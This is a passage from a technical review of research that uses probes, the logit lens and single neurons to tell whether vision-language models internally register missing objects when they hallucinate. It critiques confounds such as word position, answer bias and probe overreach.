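For seven of the eight models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicts hallucinations well. The best layer for the probe is often in the middle or upper half of the model, and Molmo-7B's probe reaches 0.937 halfway through. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, the seven probes caught 57 to 80% of the hallucinations, but only 49 to 57% of their warnings were right because hallucinations are relatively rare.

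The probe scores 0.862 in the first layer of Llama-3.2-11B, before any information from the image has reached the model's text positions, so that score must come from the text of the prompt. The highest score at any layer the researchers tested was 0.926, so the image appears to account for at most a small part of the probe's success.

The text can predict errors because some kinds of question are much harder than others. Error rates averaged 47% for questions about video sequences and about 7% for questions about attributes such as color, so a probe could do quite well just by recognizing the kind of question. That can't explain all of the probes' performance, since the average AUROC within attribute questions was still 0.863, but attribute questions also differ from one another in wording and difficulty. The researchers balanced the training and test sets by type of hallucination, but they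 don't describe any step to keep questions about the same photo in the same set.

The encoder scores have a similar explanation. The averaged encoder output doesn't depend on the question, so it can't show that the thing asked about is missing, though it can show that a picture is of a kind that causes errors, such as a complicated diagram. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks' pictures would produce the same scores. Kogilathota and colleagues instead suggest that models with high encoder scores, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, encode stronger signals about grounding at an early stage.

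A model can also recognize what is in a picture and still answer wrongly. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four VLMs on questions that need outside knowledge, after removing questions that any of the models could answer from a blank picture. In one example, a model mistook Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. In another, it recognized a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong native region. Probes predicted recognition better from states at image positions, but predicted a correct answer better from states at the end of the prompt. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) likewise found that combining detectors trained on several internal states worked better than using any one alone. A single error score combines these signals, so it doesn't identify which one raised it.

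### Invented words at equal confidence

Studying confident hallucinations requires comparing cases where the model is equally sure, and Wang and Lai ran a test close to this. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B write captions. For each object in a caption, they showed the model the photo again without the caption and asked whether the object was there, for example, "Is there a kettle in this image?"

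For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of "yes" separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. The models denied 44 to 62% of the objects they had invented and affirmed the rest, often with the same confidence as for real objects.

Wang and Lai then grouped the mentions by this probability. Within a group, the model's own answer separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.77. Adding a linear probe on the hidden state at the object's name in the caption raised this to 0.65 to 0.86. The most informative layers were 40 to 60% of the way through each model.

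The probe learned without human labels, although the researchers did use labels to choose its layers. It started from four warning signs:

- the state changes little when a gray picture replaces the photo;
- the state is unlike those for objects in other pictures;
- the state has drifted away from the directions that the image tokens occupy;
- the model's later layers favor no particular next word.

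The method labeled the 12.5% most suspicious mentions as invented and the 50% least suspicious as real, trained a probe on those labels, and repeated the process. The resulting probe reached 90 to 94% of the score of a probe trained on human labels. This makes it less likely that the probe merely learned the annotators' habits.

The gain on confident hallucinations improved captions only slightly. When the system removed the same share of objects with and without the probe, the probe prevented a net 22 more hallucinations on MSCOCO across all four models, with a 95% interval of 6 to 39. On AMBER, another benchmark, it prevented 8 more, which could be due to chance.

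The two sources of information also come from different runs. The hidden state in the caption can encode the word's position and what the model has already written, but the separate question includes neither. Mentions with equal confidence can still come from different parts of a caption, and later ones are more likely to be invented. The drift signal is especially likely to reflect position, because information from the image tends to fade as a caption continues. Part of the gain from hidden states may therefore come from knowing the word's position.

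### Asking whether an object is visible

*Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B (hallucination detection)*, a model card with instructions for using a released probe, avoids this problem by reading the hidden state during a follow-up question instead of during the caption. For each object that LLaVA-1.5-7B has named, the model is asked whether at least one is visible, and its state at the answer position is saved after layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The same question is then run without the image, and those states are subtracted from the first set to give a difference that reflects what the image contributed. Small neural networks were trained on 202,000 pairs of photos and nouns and tested on different photos.

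The card reports average precision, which measures how pure a list of suspected hallucinations stays as it gets longer:

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B's own answer score, same run | 0.718 |
| Probe on states during captioning | 0.781 |
| Separate VLM with 122 billion parameters | 0.826 |
| Probe on states during the visibility question | 0.876 |

This is one of the more direct tests of absence. The probe has to work for many nouns, and the question has the same form each time. The run doesn't include the caption, so the probe can't use the word's position in it.

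The probe outperforms the model's own score, 0.876 to 0.718, but it was also trained on 202,000 labeled examples, while the model's score had no such training. The card describes the gap as purely a difference between internal states and outputs, but some of it may come from the probe learning which nouns LLaVA tends to invent, or which objects MSCOCO's annotators tend to skip. A fairer comparison would train a similar network on the noun and the model's output scores.

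When the probe ranked only mentions of the same noun against each other, its AUROC was 0.937, so its success can't be explained by some nouns, such as "fork", being invented more often than others, such as "dog". The much larger VLM scored 0.930 on this measure, so the probe's clearer lead in average precision may come partly from differences between nouns. The card gives no same-noun figure for LLaVA's own answer, so we don't know how much more information the hidden states contain than the answer when the noun is held fixed.

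### A dog behind a black rectangle

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, trained probes on ordinary photos and tested them on photos with the object hidden. They built their benchmark, POPEv2, by covering one object with a black rectangle in each of 500 images from MSCOCO's training set. LLaVA-1.5-7B output "yes" for 95.4% of the visible objects and 51% of the hidden ones.

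The probing experiment used only LLaVA-1.5-7B and only dogs as the object. The probes were trained on about 7,000 photos, half of them with a dog, and tested on 177 photos in which a rectangle covered the dog. They correctly classified about 95 to 100% of the test photos as showing no dog. The model itself answered correctly for 80.79%.

The model was right for 143 photos and wrongly said yes for the other 34. The last-layer probe on image positions was right for 168 of the same photos, so it must have been right for at least 25 of those 34. Taken at face value, this shows that the dog's absence could be read from the hidden states in most cases where the model said there was a dog.

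However, the correct label for every test photo is "no dog", so a probe that always outputs "no dog" would score 100%. A black rectangle might push any probe towards that answer. Photos with a visible dog and a rectangle elsewhere would have tested this. The model and the probe may also differ only in their thresholds, since the probe learned from balanced examples and LLaVA leans towards "yes".

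The researchers attribute the failure to the output layer because the information is in the last layer's states but missing from the answer. But their probe averages the states at all image positions, while the output layer reads only the last position of the prompt. Their comparison therefore doesn't establish that the output layer is at fault, since the information could have been lost between the image positions and the last position.

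As further support, the researchers retrained only the output layer, which raised correct answers about hidden objects from 49% to 84.2%. But the published scores imply that correct answers about visible objects fell from 95.4% to about 82%. Most of the change was a reduced bias towards answering "yes", since sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 while the criterion moved from −0.86 to 0.04.

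### Word position as a shortcut

The best-documented confound for probes on captions is the position of the word. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) examined how much LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the image when it names an object. At most individual positions in the caption, the model attends to the image at least as much for invented objects as for real ones. Averaged across positions, however, attention is higher for real objects, which can look like a sign of grounding.

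An example with made-up numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose attention early in a caption is 0.30 for real objects and 0.32 for invented ones, and later it is 0.10 and 0.12. If 80% of the real objects come early but only 20% of the invented ones do, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Invented objects then get more attention at each position but less overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. Repetition has a similar effect, because models mention real objects more often, and first mentions get more attention than later ones.

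Zohrabi and colleagues measured how informative such cues are. They trained detectors on attention weights and output confidence, which are internal signals but not hidden states.

| Information available to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition only | 0.817 |
| Attention and output confidence only | 0.921 |
| Both | 0.935 |

The internal signals do much better than the position cues, but they also contain information about position, since attention to the image falls as a caption continues. A detector that used both sources still scored about 0.88 on a test set where position no longer predicted the label, so a good part of the signal comes from something other than position.

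A harder test measures how much detectors still rely on an object's position in the caption. The researchers chose invented objects from early in captions and real objects from late in them, the reverse of the usual pattern. An ordinary detector got 52.7% right. The researchers' own method, which trains on balanced positions and adds the effect of position separately, got 62.3%, compared with its usual 90%.

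*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in published detectors that compute a fixed score instead of training a probe. Across six VLMs, a word's position in the caption alone gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89. The average was 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best of five scores based on internal signals.

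To test whether the scores relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and recomputed its score with LLaVA-1.5-13B. For comparison, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object's position about the same. Position explained 93 and 98% of the drop for two scores based on attention, and about 20 and 67% for two based on similarity between hidden states. A trained probe may not have the same weakness, but ordinary training doesn't penalize it for learning position.

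Yes/no questions remove the position cue, because the answer is a single word. When Zohrabi and colleagues adapted their detector to POPE's MSCOCO questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 86.8 to 90.7%. The published precision and recall imply that wrong "yes" answers rose slightly, from about 5.0 to 6.6% of questions about absent objects. The improvement came from questions about present objects that the model had wrongly answered "no", so it is not evidence of an unused absence signal.

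### Decodable information that the answers don't reflect

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* that even a very accurate probe can suggest more visual knowledge than a model uses. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, from the camera's point of view, and trained a linear probe to predict the correct direction from the model's hidden state just before the answer. Then they replaced the photo with a plain gray image and asked again.

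| Direction | Probe | Probe with shuffled labels | Answers with photo | Answers with gray picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 57% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 63% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 55% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe was most accurate for above and below, where the model's answers didn't depend on the photo. The model leaned towards "above" and was right about 99% of the time when that was the correct answer, but only about 40% of the time when the correct answer was "below". Replacing the photo with a gray picture made no difference, and neither did replacing it with an unrelated real photo, so the result isn't due to gray pictures being unusual. For front and behind, the photo made the answers worse than guessing. Liao and colleagues found similar patterns across fourteen VLMs.

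Strengthening the direction in the hidden states associated with above and below raised accuracy by about 21 points, but it also raised accuracy by 19 points with the gray picture, so most of the gain did not depend on seeing. Without the gray picture, the gain would have looked like visual knowledge that the model had failed to use.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe was reading the model's default expectation. That may be right, since the words "lamp" and "floor" already suggest which object is higher. However, they tested the answers and the intervention with the gray picture, but not the probe. The probe's 94.1% score could also reflect visual information that the model didn't use in its answers. Running the probe on states from the gray picture would help distinguish these explanations.

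The same check needs a small change for missing objects. Every object is absent from a gray picture, so a kettle probe that outputs "absent" there is correct. The check should instead test whether the probe's scores on gray pictures still predict which of the original photos had no kettle. If they do, the probe relies partly on the wording of the question.

### Random labels and new objects

Shuffling the labels before training shows how well a probe can do when there is no real relationship to learn. A large gap between the real and shuffled scores shows that the probe found a real pattern. The shuffled scores in the table above are higher than 50% partly because some answers are more common than others. Hong and Quan's random labels in the blank-image experiment gave about 50%.

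The probe may still have learned the wrong pattern. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to every cue at once, including word position and the kind of scene. A probe that uses only word position would therefore do well with the real labels and fail with shuffled ones, just as a probe that detects absence would.

Testing on new material can expose some of these shortcuts. *TruthPrInt* reports that some features of hallucination transfer across datasets and models once the hidden states are mapped into a shared space. This is evidence that the features don't depend on a cue found in only one dataset. They could still reflect word position, because hallucinations come later in captions from many models and datasets.

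Transfer between kinds of object matters more for absence. A probe trained only on dogs gives no evidence about kettles, and the POPEv2 experiment didn't test any other object. A probe trained on many nouns, such as the visibility probe, is better evidence of a general signal, but that probe's test set uses new photos of the same 80 kinds of object. Testing the probe on categories left out of its training would be a closer test of the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

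Even a good probe makes mistakes in both directions, by relying on an irrelevant cue or by missing evidence that is there. Veikherman and colleagues allow for both when they derive limits on the share of a model's errors in which the evidence was present, μ:

1 − P(not detected) / P(not detected after weakening) ≤ μ ≤ P(detected) / P(detected after strengthening)

All the probabilities refer to cases where the model answered incorrectly. One might strengthen the evidence by drawing a box around the relevant object, or weaken it by blurring the object. Suppose a probe finds the evidence in 60% of the errors, in 90% after strengthening and in 30% after weakening. The share then lies between 1 − 0.4/0.7 ≈ 43% and 0.6/0.9 ≈ 67%.

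The limits hold only if the probe does at least as well on real cases as on edited pictures. It must detect evidence at least as often when the evidence is really there as when an edit has strengthened it, and it must report no evidence at least as often when the evidence is really absent as when an edit has weakened it. The method suits questions about the color of a visible car. A missing kettle has no region to box or blur, so the limits would need a different kind of edit, such as making the whole counter clearer or less clear.

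### Whether the probe does the looking itself

A probe can also combine information that the VLM never combined. In the dog experiment, for example, the probes scored close to 100% on the encoder's output, before the language model had processed it. They had learned what dogs look like, so they could check for one without being given the question. Their success shows that the visual tokens contain enough information to tell that a dog is missing, but not that LLaVA worked this out when someone asked about a dog.

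*UniProbe*, by Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, trains a larger detector on hidden states from the image patches, the question and the response, along with the attention between them. One part processes the image as a two-dimensional grid, another processes the connections between positions, and a third processes the response in order. On POPE, the detector's F1 score was 63.1, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier method. Using it to reject suspicious words during generation reduced object hallucinations by up to 55%.

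Those results are useful for preventing errors, and the detector never changes the VLM. But a detector with this structure could itself be comparing the visual tokens with the response. Its success is evidence about what can be worked out from the VLM's internal states, but much weaker evidence that the VLM had worked it out.

In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) built probes on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Replacing a linear final layer with a small neural network helped a little. Giving the probe access to the image positions helped much more, which suggests that the probe was doing some of the comparison itself.

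Their probes also used responses from a dataset, with a prompt that told the model to look for hallucinations, so the results provide little evidence about what a model registers while making its own mistakes. Adding the probes to a committee of VLM judges didn't improve it, because the probes and judges tended to make the same errors. The researchers say it is unclear whether such probes reveal how hallucination works or exploit surface features of the language.

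Simple probes reduce the problem but don't remove it. A single weighted sum can't do much computing, but the training labels still determine which direction in the hidden states the probe uses. The rest of the model might never use that direction, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

### What survives these checks

The best-supported claim is modest: LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states at the answer position differ depending on whether the object it is asked about is in the image, even among objects it has already named in a caption. This difference appears in new photos, in comparisons within the same noun and without the caption present, which rules out several simple explanations. The result is consistent with the model representing how much evidence there is for the object, and only part of that evidence affecting its answer. Evidence from more models suggests that hidden states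 carry additional information when confidence is equal, but Wang and Lai's comparison would need to hold word position fixed to be as strong.

The visibility probe could still be relying on other differences between the scenes. Photos in which LLaVA invents a fork may differ from photos with real forks in the food, the table or the distance of the camera. Testing the probe on pairs of photos that differ only in whether a fork is present would address this, especially if LLaVA gave "yes" about the same probability for both.

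None of these results shows that a model explicitly represents an object's absence. Every successful probe described here could have worked by detecting only that the hidden state held less evidence for a kettle. Distinguishing these explanations would also require runs in which the photo has no kettle and the prompt doesn't mention one.

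## Reading image positions and single neurons

The logit lens isn't trained, so unlike a trained probe, it can't learn to combine information that the model never combined. Researchers have mostly used it at the image positions. Another approach is to look for single neurons that respond to a word when nothing in the photo matches it.

### Words at the image positions

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* found that many visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B match no word at first but come to resemble words as they pass through the model's layers. Some patches of a patterned sweater decoded to "swe", "diam" and "cross". In 170 photos with a large object, the object's name was the top word for an average of 23.7% of its patches in the best layer, usually about three quarters of the way through the model. For Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. The measure is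 strict, since a sweater patch that decodes to "diam" counts as a miss.

The information about an object is also located in the visual tokens at and around the object's position in the image. The researchers took photos with a small object and replaced the tokens for the object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576, with an average token. This turned 51% of LLaVA's correct "yes" answers about the object into "no" and removed the object from 72% of the descriptions. Replacing 40 random tokens changed none of the answers and about 2% of the descriptions.

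These results concern objects that were present in the photos. The researchers kept only photos in which LLaVA identified the object in the original but not after noise covered it, which excluded cases where the model names an object because the scene suggests it.

A word decoded from an image position may have no effect on the output. In a photo of apples, some background patches decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Removing those tokens didn't change LLaVA's description, and the numbers still appeared in the readout.

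The lens can also miss what a patch encodes, so a low score for "kettle" may mean only that the lens decoded the patch badly. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that image patches in later layers often decode to commas or to words like "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component that the patches' states shared with ordinary text, patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". *LatentLens* (2026) concludes that earlier lenses underestimate how many visual tokens are interpretable. With one such lens, fewer than 20% of the tokens were interpretable in models built on the language model Qwen2, compared with 34 to 62% in those built on OLMo.

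### Real objects and invented ones

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, turned the lens into a score for each object, which they call internal confidence:

c(object) = highest probability of the object's name at any image position in any layer

If "kettle" reaches a probability of 0.6 at one patch in one layer and is lower everywhere else, its score is 0.6. Scores were generally higher for objects in the photo than for absent ones. The researchers then compared real and invented objects in the models' own captions. The table gives AUROCs for how well two scores separated them. Output probability is the probability the model gave the word when it wrote the caption.

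| Model | Output probability | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B looks large mostly because its output probability performed so poorly here. Song and colleagues got up to about 0.75 from output-based measures in captions by LLaVA-1.5 models, which is better than the result from internal confidence.

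The score is the highest value found anywhere, so a single misread patch can raise it. It can also be too low for a plainly visible object. Jiang and colleagues suspect that "person" often scores low because patches showing people decode to more specific words, such as "skier" or "girl". Veikherman and colleagues used internal confidence to tell the region containing an object from the rest of the photo, and got an AUROC of only 0.53 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.58 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

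Jiang and colleagues also edited objects out. They took the hidden state t that the model's text side produces for an object's name and subtracted it from the state h at each image position where the two pointed in similar directions:

h′ = h − α (h · t / ‖t‖²) t, if h · t > 0

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of h that points along t. For LLaVA, α was 3.5, which leaves a component 2.5 times the original size in the opposite direction, so the edit does more than erase evidence for the object. It removed 86.0% of the invented objects from LLaVA's captions but only 6.9% of the real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%.

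The researchers conclude that invented objects leave weaker traces in the image states. The scores above fit that conclusion, but any disturbance might remove invented objects from a caption more easily than real ones. An edit of the same size in an unrelated direction would test this.

Removing invented objects also led the model to invent new ones. When the researchers edited out all the invented objects in a photo at once, 72.8% of them disappeared from LLaVA's captions, but the total number of invented objects fell only from 4,372 to 3,348, so roughly 2,200 new ones must have appeared. The edit often changed which absent object the model named without stopping it from naming one.

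In practice, nobody knows in advance which objects are invented, so Jiang and colleagues edited out every object for which the model's internal confidence was low. This reduced invented objects by 23.8% for LLaVA and 25.7% for InstructBLIP compared with ordinary captioning.

### Thirty-nine photos without a lamp

Captions don't show what happens when a question suggests an absent object. A small 2026 experiment tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with 39 photos that had no lamp. When asked "Is there a lamp in this image?", the model said "yes" for all 39. It also said "yes" for every photo with a lamp, so its answers didn't indicate whether a lamp was present.

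The experiment read the image positions with the Jacobian lens, which is related to the logit lens and which Anthropic developed for language models. It estimates which words would become more likely, now or later in the output, if a hidden state changed slightly. The table gives the median rank of an object's name among the model's 32,000 tokens, where 1 is the strongest.

| Object | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
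|---|---|---|
| In the photo | 16 | 11 |
| Absent, named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent, not named | 430 | 3,142 |

By both measures, the image states supported the lamp much less than the objects that were there, even though the model had just answered "yes". LLaVA did far better when the question offered a choice, as in "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" It gave exactly the right word in 75 of 78 trials, which covered each photo with the options in both orders. In two others it answered "Dalmatian" for a dog, and its only real mistake was calling a phone a car.

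The model could choose correctly just by having stronger evidence for the dog than for the lamp, so its choice doesn't show that it represented the lamp's absence. The lens results don't show this either, because the lens scores words and so can show weak support for "lamp" but has no score for "no lamp". The simplest reading is that LLaVA had little evidence for a lamp, but its threshold for answering "yes" was so low that it did so anyway.

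Naming the lamp in the question also made it easier to read from the image positions, improving its rank from 430 to 111. This may be because the question came before the image, so the word "lamp" could influence the states at the image positions. The change was towards presence, whereas a system marking the lamp as missing might be expected to change in the opposite direction.

The experiment covered only one model and 13 kinds of object, which limits what it can show. Some tokens may also rank higher than others regardless of the photo, which could explain part of the gap. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denies 69 to 89% of absent objects on POPE, so the constant "yes" in this experiment may be partly due to the unusual order of question and image.

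The same experiment swapped the directions for two words in the states of the prompt and image. After "dog" and "cat" were swapped, LLaVA described a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. The readable directions can therefore affect descriptions, although the answer flipped only when the swap was 1.25 to 1.5 times as strong as a full exchange.

### Evidence for the right color

The lamp experiment suggests that a model can hold useful visual evidence and still answer wrongly. Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often this happens for questions like "What is the color of the car?" They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photos, and listed the possible answers in each question.

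Their method, VELens, compares ranks from the logit lens. For a yellow car, the score at one visual token in one layer is:

s = competing words ranked below "yellow" ÷ all competing words

If "yellow" ranks ahead of eight of ten other colors, s is 0.8, even if a comma ranks ahead of all the colors. This avoids some of the trouble with punctuation. VELens averages s over the patches inside the car's annotated box to get one number per layer, and a small classifier uses those numbers to predict whether there is evidence for yellow. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. The best version of this probe used the model's attention to the box, and the classifier and probe together reached an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

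The probes still found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues then applied the limits they had derived for imperfect probes, using noise over the object to weaken the evidence. The lower limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's limit allows for the probes wrongly reporting evidence in up to about 31% of the cases where it is missing, because they still reported it about that often after the noise was added.

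Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. To get short lists of answers, the researchers merged detailed labels, so that beige counts as white, cylindrical as curved and octagonal as triangular. A model that calls a cylindrical cup "round" is marked wrong, and VELens may then find evidence for "curved" and count it as evidence the model failed to use. VELens also tests only for evidence of the correct answer. If the hidden states supported the model's wrong answer just as strongly, it would be more accurate to call the evidence ambiguous than unused.

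The estimates also don't carry over to missing objects. Every question was about a property of something in the photo, so there was always a region to examine and a word that should rank highly there. If there's no kettle, "kettle" should rank low everywhere, but it would also rank low if the encoder had failed to encode a kettle that was there. Veikherman and colleagues suggest extending VELens to questions about presence by scoring the whole image, but they haven't tested this.

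To test whether the model could be made to use the evidence, they increased the attention from every question token to the object's region, multiplying its weight by about 7 before attention was rescaled. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but the model still answered incorrectly in about three quarters of the cases where the evidence was supposedly usable.

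### Attention to the right region

Attention also indicates whether a model has found the relevant part of an image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) used questions for which people had marked the region containing the answer, such as a line of text on a receipt. In models from several families, the deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. The best layers picked out the marked patches with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85, depending on the model.

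A model can attend to the total on a receipt and still mistake a 3 for an 8 because the visual information itself is bad. To test whether models fail to use good visual information, Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of each image that had received little attention and asked the question again. Exact-match accuracy rose by 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points for the two Qwen2.5-VL and two Gemma 3 models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, 11.1 points, but because of a memory problem, its darkened areas were chosen using Qwen2.5-VL's attention. Its gain therefore shows that it benefits from a hint, but is little evidence of what its own attention had found.

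When an object is missing from an image, there is no correct region for the model to attend to. A model asked about a kettle might attend to the stove whether or not a kettle is on it, so the location of its attention can't show that it detected no kettle there.

### Neurons that respond to missing things

All the evidence so far concerns traces of objects that are present. The best candidate for a signal that directly marks absence comes from Kim and colleagues, who looked for one in the feed-forward networks of LLaVA-1.5-7B. At every position, each network computes thousands of intermediate numbers and then combines them into its output. A neuron here is one of those numbers, and the model has 352,256 of them.

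The researchers built 600 pairs of photos that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. Both photos in a pair came with the same two questions, one fitting each photo. The correct answer to "Is the dog lying on the bed?" is "no" for the first photo and "yes" for the second, so neither the word "bed" nor its position can reveal the answer.

LLaVA correctly answered 95.2% of the questions that fitted the photo and 48.0% of those that didn't. Yet it correctly answered 88.6% of open questions such as "What is the dog lying on?" If those questions cover the same photos evenly, LLaVA could name what was there in at least three quarters of the cases where it wrongly said yes.

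To find the neurons, Kim and colleagues recorded each one's activation at the word that differed, using only questions that LLaVA had answered correctly. They sorted the activations into bins and measured how little the two distributions overlapped:

S = 1 − Σ √(p(k) q(k))

Here p(k) is the share of activations in bin k when the thing was present, and q(k) is the share when it was absent. With two bins, a neuron that is in the high bin for 20% of present words and 80% of absent ones has an S of 0.2. At 5% and 95%, S is 0.56. A neuron with the same distribution in both cases scores 0.

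The highest scores were in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the other models the researchers examined. A comparison between question and image could plausibly happen there, because image information reaches the end of the prompt in the middle to late layers. In the published examples, the neurons responded strongly to absent words and more weakly to present ones. But S is equally high for a neuron that does the reverse, so some of the selected neurons may respond more strongly to present words.

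Because the selection included only correctly answered questions, every absent word in it led to a "no". The neurons could therefore have been tracking the coming answer, like the "no" neurons in Merten and Nieder's monkeys. Kim and colleagues also checked questions that the models got wrong, and the neurons stayed highly active at absent words even when the model gave "no" a low probability. This is closer to what a representation of absence requires than any result from the lenses, because the neurons' activity matches the photo even when the answer is wrong.

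### Silencing and doubling the neurons

Kim and colleagues then zeroed or doubled the activations of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 8 to 16 at the meaningful words of the question. These 900 neurons are about 0.26% of the model's neurons. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Change | Right when present | Right when absent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
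| None | 95.2% | 48.0% | 1.61 | −0.86 |
| 900 random neurons silenced | 95.2% | 48.5% | 1.62 | −0.85 |
| 900 selected neurons silenced | 96.0% | 41.5% | 1.54 | −0.98 |
| 900 random neurons doubled | 95.2% | 47.7% | 1.60 | −0.86 |
| 900 selected neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% | 1.67 | −0.82 |

The selected neurons have an effect that random ones don't. Silencing them made LLaVA say "yes" to more absent things, and doubling them made it say "yes" to fewer. However, silencing them changed the bias (c) more than the sensitivity (d′). If the neurons only pushed every answer towards "no", the same rise in false yeses would have raised accuracy on present things to about 96.6%, and the actual accuracy was 96.0%. LLaVA was already so accurate on present things that this test can hardly distinguish a signal for absence from a general push towards "no".

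The effects are also modest. After the doubling, LLaVA still wrongly said "yes" to almost half the absent things. This may be because other neurons carry the same information, or because the later layers make little use of it.

### A detector built from the neurons

Kim and colleagues got a larger effect by bypassing the model's answer. They trained a small classifier on the neurons' activations and had it answer "no" whenever it flagged a word in the question as absent, and "yes" otherwise. This makes it a supervised probe, but one that reads only selected neurons at the words of the question. They trained it on their own dataset and then applied it to POPE. These are the results on the adversarial questions, with d′ calculated from the published rates:

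| Model | Right on present, before → after | Right on absent, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.7% → 78.2% | 68.8% → 91.5% | 79.8% → 84.8% | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 88.8% → 77.5% | 81.9% → 94.0% | 85.3% → 85.7% | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 92.9% → 73.7% | 54.8% → 92.5% | 73.8% → 83.1% | 1.6 → 2.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.7% → 72.4% | 65.2% → 92.3% | 74.9% → 82.4% | 1.4 → 2.0 |
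| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.6% → 76.5% | 89.1% → 94.5% | 86.8% → 85.5% | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.1% → 78.0% | 79.3% → 89.9% | 82.2% → 84.0% | 1.9 → 2.0 |

Much of the improvement on absent objects comes from a shift towards answering "no", which also lowers accuracy on present objects for every model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the criterion moves from −0.42 to 0.30. Removing LLaVA's bias alone would have given an accuracy of only about 82%, so it doesn't fully explain the detector's 84.8%. The rise in d′ suggests that the neurons contain information about absent objects that LLaVA's own answers don't fully use. For Qwen2-VL-7B, d′ barely changes and overall accuracy falls, so the detector does little more than shift answers towards "no".

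The detector helped less with LLaVA's captions. The share of captions or sentences with an invented object fell only from 60.0 to 58.6%, though InstructBLIP's fell from 65.2 to 49.4%. The neurons respond to a word that the model reads, so in captions they can flag an invented fork only after the model has written "fork" and taken the word back in as input. The system then has to go back and choose another word. Kim and colleagues also found that the neurons' responses weaken as the text gets longer, so they hid all but the latest sentence when measuring the responses.

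### Absence or mismatch

The neurons might respond to any conflict between the question and the image, not only to a missing object. This is likely because Kim and colleagues selected them using pairs of photos that differed in the subject, the action or the object. For example, a question about a standing woman conflicts with a photo of her sitting, even though no object is missing.

Another test also favors a mismatch signal. The researchers showed models photos of things like an empty clothes hanger and asked, "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" The right answer is "yes", even though the photo contains no clothes. The detector answered 90 to 98% of such questions correctly in three models. A code that became active for every absent object should have flagged "clothes". The hanger itself may have provided enough evidence for the word to prevent this, but the result is also what one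 would expect if the neurons responded to a false description of the photo.

Other results suggest that the signal isn't a good detector of mismatches in general. Kim and colleagues applied their detector to SEED-Bench, a broader benchmark, after turning its multiple-choice questions into yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose in all nine categories, including color and other attributes, counting and reading text. But the answer to about three quarters of the converted questions is "no", so answering "no" more often raises accuracy by itself. The published rates imply that d′ fell in every category, for example from 1.5 to 1.2 for attributes and from 1.2 to 0.5 for counting. d′ is calculated by assuming bell curves of equal width, so these figures could be off when the bias changes this much, but they don't suggest that the detector recognized a wrong color or number better than LLaVA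 did.

So the neurons may respond to a narrower mismatch, where the question describes a thing or action that the photo doesn't show. Their activity would still reflect more than low evidence for a kettle, since it depends on the question. But it might not be a judgement that the kettle is missing. A neuron could respond to every content word by default and stop responding when the image supports the word. If so, it should be just as active at "kettle" when the model receives no image.

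Asking whether an object is absent would separate absence from mismatch more directly. If a photo shows a counter with no kettle and the question is "Is the counter free of kettles?", the kettle is missing but the description is true. Neurons that represent the missing kettle should be active at the word "kettles", while neurons that respond to a false description should not be.

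## Interventions that test whether the signal is used

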